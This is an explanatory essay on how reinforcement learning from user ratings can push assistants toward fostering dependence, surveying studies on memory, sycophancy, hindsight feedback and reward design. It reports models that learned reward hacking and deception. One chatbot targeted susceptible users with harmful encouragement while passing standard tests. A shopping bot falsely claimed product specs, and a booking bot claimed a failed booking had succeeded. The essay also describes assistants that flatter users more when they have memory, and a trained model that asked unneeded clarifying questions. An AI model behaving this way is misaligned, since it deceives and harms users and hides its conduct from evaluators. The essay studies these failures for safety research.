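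### Why ratings of single replies can favour dependence

Many developers train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher on average. The score depends only on the message and the reply, not on how the user is doing a month later.

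Suppose a woman asks for the fourth time this week whether her friend is angry with her. The assistant could tell her that everything is fine and that she can always check here, or it could comfort her and ask what she would think if someone else had received the friend's message. A rater who reads only this exchange may find both replies equally warm, as people did in Wang's experiment with reassuring and coping-focused companions. Training on such ratings would not favor the reply that helps her cope.

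Preference models can make the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues tested one explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On synthetic prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply more likely to weaken the user's own judgement. They suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what people want, but also that people may really want to defer. If people do, training an assistant to resist them would be paternalistic.

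### Adding up ratings over many sessions

An obvious remedy is to count later sessions too. If R is the total rating of all the replies in one session, the objective for many sessions is:

J = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later sessions count. At 0 only the first session counts, and at 1 all sessions count equally. When γ is above 0, training can penalize a reply for harm that shows up weeks later, but only if the harm lowers the user's ratings.

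The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues shows why training on a longer horizon isn't enough. Over 20 sessions, the warm models' lead in engagingness over the cold ones fell from 11 points to 4 but never disappeared. The lead totals about 150 points across the sessions, so training on the total would still have favoured the warm models, even though they made people sadder when the conversations ended.

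The result might reverse over many more sessions. Engagingness fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm models and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so the warm models' lead shrank by about 0.36 points per session. The last two rows of the table are linear extrapolations of this trend.

| Sessions counted | Warm models' lead in the last session | Total lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 4 | about 150 |
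| 32 | 0 | about 170 |
| 62 | −11 | about 0 |

If the warm models' lead kept shrinking, the cold models would need about 62 weekday sessions, or 12 weeks, to catch up in total. But the trial stopped after four weeks, and the lead might have levelled off at 3 points. Even if it kept shrinking forever, the warm models would have a higher discounted total for any discount factor γ below about 0.97.

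Adding up ratings also rewards an assistant for being used more often. An assistant that a user rates 80 out of 100 and opens three times a week earns 240 points, while one she rates 70 but opens five times a week earns 350. An assistant's score could rise even as a user wants it more but likes it less. Averaging the ratings removes this incentive, but the warm models would still have won by 7.4 points after 20 sessions.

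Changing the question users answer would have made more difference. Over the month, people rated the warm models only 0.2 points more helpful than the cold ones, which could easily be chance. Rewarding models for helpfulness ratings would have removed nearly all of the warm models' advantage, though it wouldn't have rewarded helping people manage alone.

### What to reward instead

To discourage dependence, the reward has to include how people do when the assistant isn't there. One possible objective is:

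J = H + aC + bE + cK − dO

- **H** is the average quality of help per session.
- **C** is how well the user later copes without the assistant, for example with a new worry.
- **E** is whether she endorses the way she uses it when someone asks her outside the conversation.
- **K** is her unaided skill at tasks she has said she wants to be able to do herself.
- **O** is over-intervention.

The letters a to d are weights. This objective is a proposal, and nobody knows what the weights should be. Researchers have measured coping and skill without AI, but mostly minutes after a single session. Ibrahim and colleagues call for new measures of reliance across many turns, which this objective would need.

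Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried a simpler objective on a small language model. It scores each reply as follows:

U = autonomy support − dependency risk − 1.25 × coercion risk + 0.35 × supportiveness

The system generates five candidate replies, scores each with four small evaluator models, and sends the best. The researchers built 2,000 synthetic dialogues around problems such as repeated reassurance-seeking and "overprotection", which is close to over-intervention. On test dialogues, the system averaged 0.41, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. A version trained on pairs of better and worse replies, instead of choosing among candidates, averaged 0.34.

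Lower coercion risk accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. Dependency risk barely changed, from 2.327 to 2.301, and accounts for about a tenth. The evaluators that chose the replies also graded them, and the only human check was one person, who preferred the new system's reply in 14 of 24 cases. The experiment shows that developers can include autonomy in an objective, but it can't show that anyone became more independent, because it scored replies and not what users did afterwards.

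### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A developer can estimate a reply's later effects by simulating what comes next. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did this within single conversations. For each reply m, given the conversation so far h and the user's goal g, they calculated a "multiturn-aware reward":

MR(m | h, g) = the average of R*(whole conversation | g) over simulated continuations

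After the assistant writes a reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. R* then scores the whole conversation for success at the task and for how engaging it was, with a penalty for length. Training favours replies that lead to high-scoring conversations. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. The untrained model's reply is based on a wrong guess about what the user wants. The trained model first replies with a question about which method to use, which brings no immediate reward but leads to working code.

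The trained models did 18.5% better on average than the best untrained versions on writing, coding and mathematics tasks. The gains are relative, and the model was small. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to at most 16.5%. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

The method could help an assistant learn when a question is worth asking, but the trained model also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, while the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. An assistant trained to ask about reliance could easily ask too often as well.

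The reward would also have to change. R* includes engagement, which could favour dependence if measured over many sessions. R* also scores the finished document, so an assistant could get a high reward even if the user learned nothing about writing.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

People can give better feedback once they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping chatbot that could see product details hidden from the customer. When they trained it on simulated customers' immediate ratings, it began falsely claiming that televisions had the resolution the customer wanted. Satisfaction rose during training while the value of customers' choices fell.

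In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the simulated customer rates the chatbot only after a model simulates the purchase and shows the customer whether the product meets the requirement. They tested the results on 200 real people, who made simulated purchases.

| Outcome for people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
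| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. A user who is becoming dependent may have a similar problem, because she can judge whether a conversation comforts her tonight but not how it will affect her over the next three months.

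The method works because nothing the chatbot says can change a television's resolution. Dependence is harder to judge this way because the assistant can change the user who gives the rating. Evidence that doesn't rely on her judgment, such as whether she can write a report during an outage, is therefore more useful than her opinion alone. Liang and colleagues also say that longer, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

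### Training across sessions with memory

In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) trained models for work that continues over many sessions. They simulated 100 users, who each had 20 sessions with the assistant and brought a new problem to every session. Every user had three preferences, such as wanting the key points at the end, and corrected the assistant when it ignored one. After each session, the assistant wrote a note about what it had learned and updated its memory.

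They then used reinforcement learning to improve the notes. The model wrote several versions, another model scored each for how completely and accurately it recorded the user's corrections, and training favoured the higher-scoring ones. One small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, solved 36.2% of the problems without memory, 35.2% with untrained notes and 39.6% with trained ones. Corrections per session fell from 2.67 to 2.01. In a study with 19 people over three sessions, an assistant with memory also needed fewer turns.

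This is training for use across sessions, but the reward depends on how well a note describes the session that has just ended, not on how the user is doing 20 sessions later. Other work from 2026 also focuses on using memory efficiently. *AutoPersona* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to select which memories a task needs, and reports better accuracy and speed. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) tests ways to decide which of a user's sessions are worth storing. *MemFold* (2026) cites several studies that used reinforcement learning to decide what a memory stores or retrieves.

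Learning preferences well could speed up dependence. An anxious user may prefer hearing a quick "it's fine" to being asked about the worry. An assistant that remembers this will reassure her faster each week, and she will correct it less often, which the method counts as progress. The simulated users were designed to accept useful information only in the form they liked, so following their preferences helped them. Their preferences also never changed, unlike those of real users.

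### Models that learned to target susceptible users

Thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users are free, so providers have a reason to train on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what such training could do. In each round, a model talked to simulated users, who marked some of its replies as good or bad. The researchers then trained the model to produce more replies like those marked good.

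In one setting, users told a therapy-like chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The researchers described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It still learned to target gameable users when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

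Ordinary testing could miss this, because a model that harms 2% of users every time and nobody else still behaves well with the other 98%. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

The fixes also worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In one task, the chatbot had learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. After filtering, it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

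These experiments used small models and no real people, and the researchers decided which users would reward bad advice, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real users are susceptible. The result is still a serious warning for an assistant with memory, because a note that someone relies on the assistant for reassurance is the kind of cue a model could learn to exploit during training. A provider that keeps such notes should leave those users' ratings out of training and check separately how the assistant treats them.

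### Does memory make an assistant flatter people more?

Memory often makes a model more likely to over-agree with the user, though not in every model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. They then gave five models personal dilemmas and measured how often the models failed to point out that the person asking had done something wrong. When a model had a memory profile of a student, this failure rate rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for GPT-5.1.

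The problem may lie in how memory systems choose what to keep. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user argued for a mistaken view, then asked a model a related question. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation and 41.2% when it had notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

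Mem0 mostly stored what the user had said and left out the assistant's objections, so whether the assistant had supported or criticised the user's view made almost no difference to the result. But when the user had admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, because the admission was in the user's own words.

The researchers then tried to fix Mem0. Warning the model that its notes might contain opinions or misconceptions cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Replacing the notes with short summaries of what both sides had said cut it to 12.8% and slightly improved the model's recall of facts from long conversations. The conversations were synthetic, and the summary method had no way to update old information, so it might work less well after a year of use.

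Turning memory off is only a partial solution. In *PersistBench* (2026), it substantially reduced flattery in all five models tested, but they still flattered users about 30% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues found that memory had little effect on users' attachment. This is compatible with the finding that a model agrees more with a user as it learns about her, since more agreement need not make her feel closer to it. But an assistant that grows more agreeable in this way is a poor judge of whether she relies on it too much.

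### What memory should carry between sessions

Bensal and colleagues' results suggest that memory should record both what the assistant said and what the user said, and keep the two separate. To help the assistant notice dependence, memory also needs to include dates, the user's own attempts and any goals she has stated. The examples below are invented.

| What happened | Risky note | Better note |
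|---|---|---|
| A woman called her sister selfish, and the assistant disagreed | "Her sister is selfish" | "3 May: she called her sister selfish for missing a party. The assistant said her sister had been at work. She wasn't convinced" |
| An anxious man kept asking whether he had offended someone | "Likes quick reassurance" | "Asked three times this week. On Sunday he said he wants to stop asking" |
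| A student drafted an essay before asking for comments | No note | "10 May: wrote the draft herself and asked about the ending" |

The better notes preserve evidence that the assistant could use in a later session to challenge the user's view or notice a change. They also store more about people's private lives, so they should have the same safeguards as any dependence monitor.

Current memory systems may not be accurate enough to train on. *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on how well they recorded and updated users' emotions over long histories, and none scored above 45%. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that models without a record of earlier sessions tended to invent users' experiences. It also found that retrieving whole sessions captured changes in users best, but also brought in redundant material. A system could therefore keep short notes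 for everyday use and, with the user's permission, return to the original session before it raises a sensitive subject.

### Putting the methods together

No single method above covers what a full training run would need, but each covers a part.

| Part of the training | What researchers have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Look ahead | Simulated continuations of one conversation | Simulated sessions over several months |
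| Judge by results | Ratings after a simulated purchase | Coping, skill and endorsement months later |
| Improve memory | Rewards for recording preferences | Rewards for recording goals, attempts and refusals |
| Protect autonomy | Scores for single replies | Scores for changes in the user |

Simulating months of conversation to score each reply would take a lot of computation. If the assistant simulated three possible futures, each with 20 sessions of ten replies, it would have to write 600 more replies to score one. With a two-turn window, as in one version of CollabLLM, it would need only six. The effect of any one reply would also be hard to detect among hundreds of others. Williams and colleagues found training unstable when they extended it to ten steps.

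An easier option is to reward the assistant for early signs that a user is managing alone. For example, it could get some credit when a student who had stopped writing first drafts brings one to the next session. The provider would then have to run a trial to check whether bringing a draft predicts later skill, since students might just paste in a rough paragraph to satisfy the assistant.

### How the reward could go wrong

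Rewarding an assistant when people use it less would be a mistake, because it could earn that reward by becoming slow, cold or tiresome. A user who moved to a companion app would also count as a success. Measuring how well people cope without the assistant would be better, but the provider must also keep surveying those who leave. Otherwise, the assistant could raise its average score by driving away the users who cope worst.

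An assistant could also change people so that they give better ratings. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and were set up to enjoy it if they did. The model learned to encourage them because happier users rated its later replies higher. Rewarding endorsement creates a similar risk. The provider could ask users at the start what they want from the assistant and later compare their use with their answers, though a mismatch wouldn't prove manipulation.

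Training on too many dependent users would encourage the assistant to intervene too often. Suppose it gains 1 point for asking a dependent user about her reliance and loses 0.1 points for asking anyone else. If 50 of 100 simulated users are dependent, asking everyone earns 50 − 5 = 45 points. In the earlier example, where 150 of 100,000 users are dependent, asking everyone would earn 150 − 9,985 = −9,835 points. The training mix should therefore be close to real use, or the penalty should be much larger.

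Finally, the assistant could learn the simulator's quirks. If simulated users always feel better after a suggestion to call a sister, the assistant will learn to suggest it to everyone, including people whose sisters frighten them. Mehri and colleagues had to drop coding tasks because their simulated users didn't behave as instructed. Training with several simulators and testing on another would reveal some of these habits, but not those caused by a flaw that all the simulators share.
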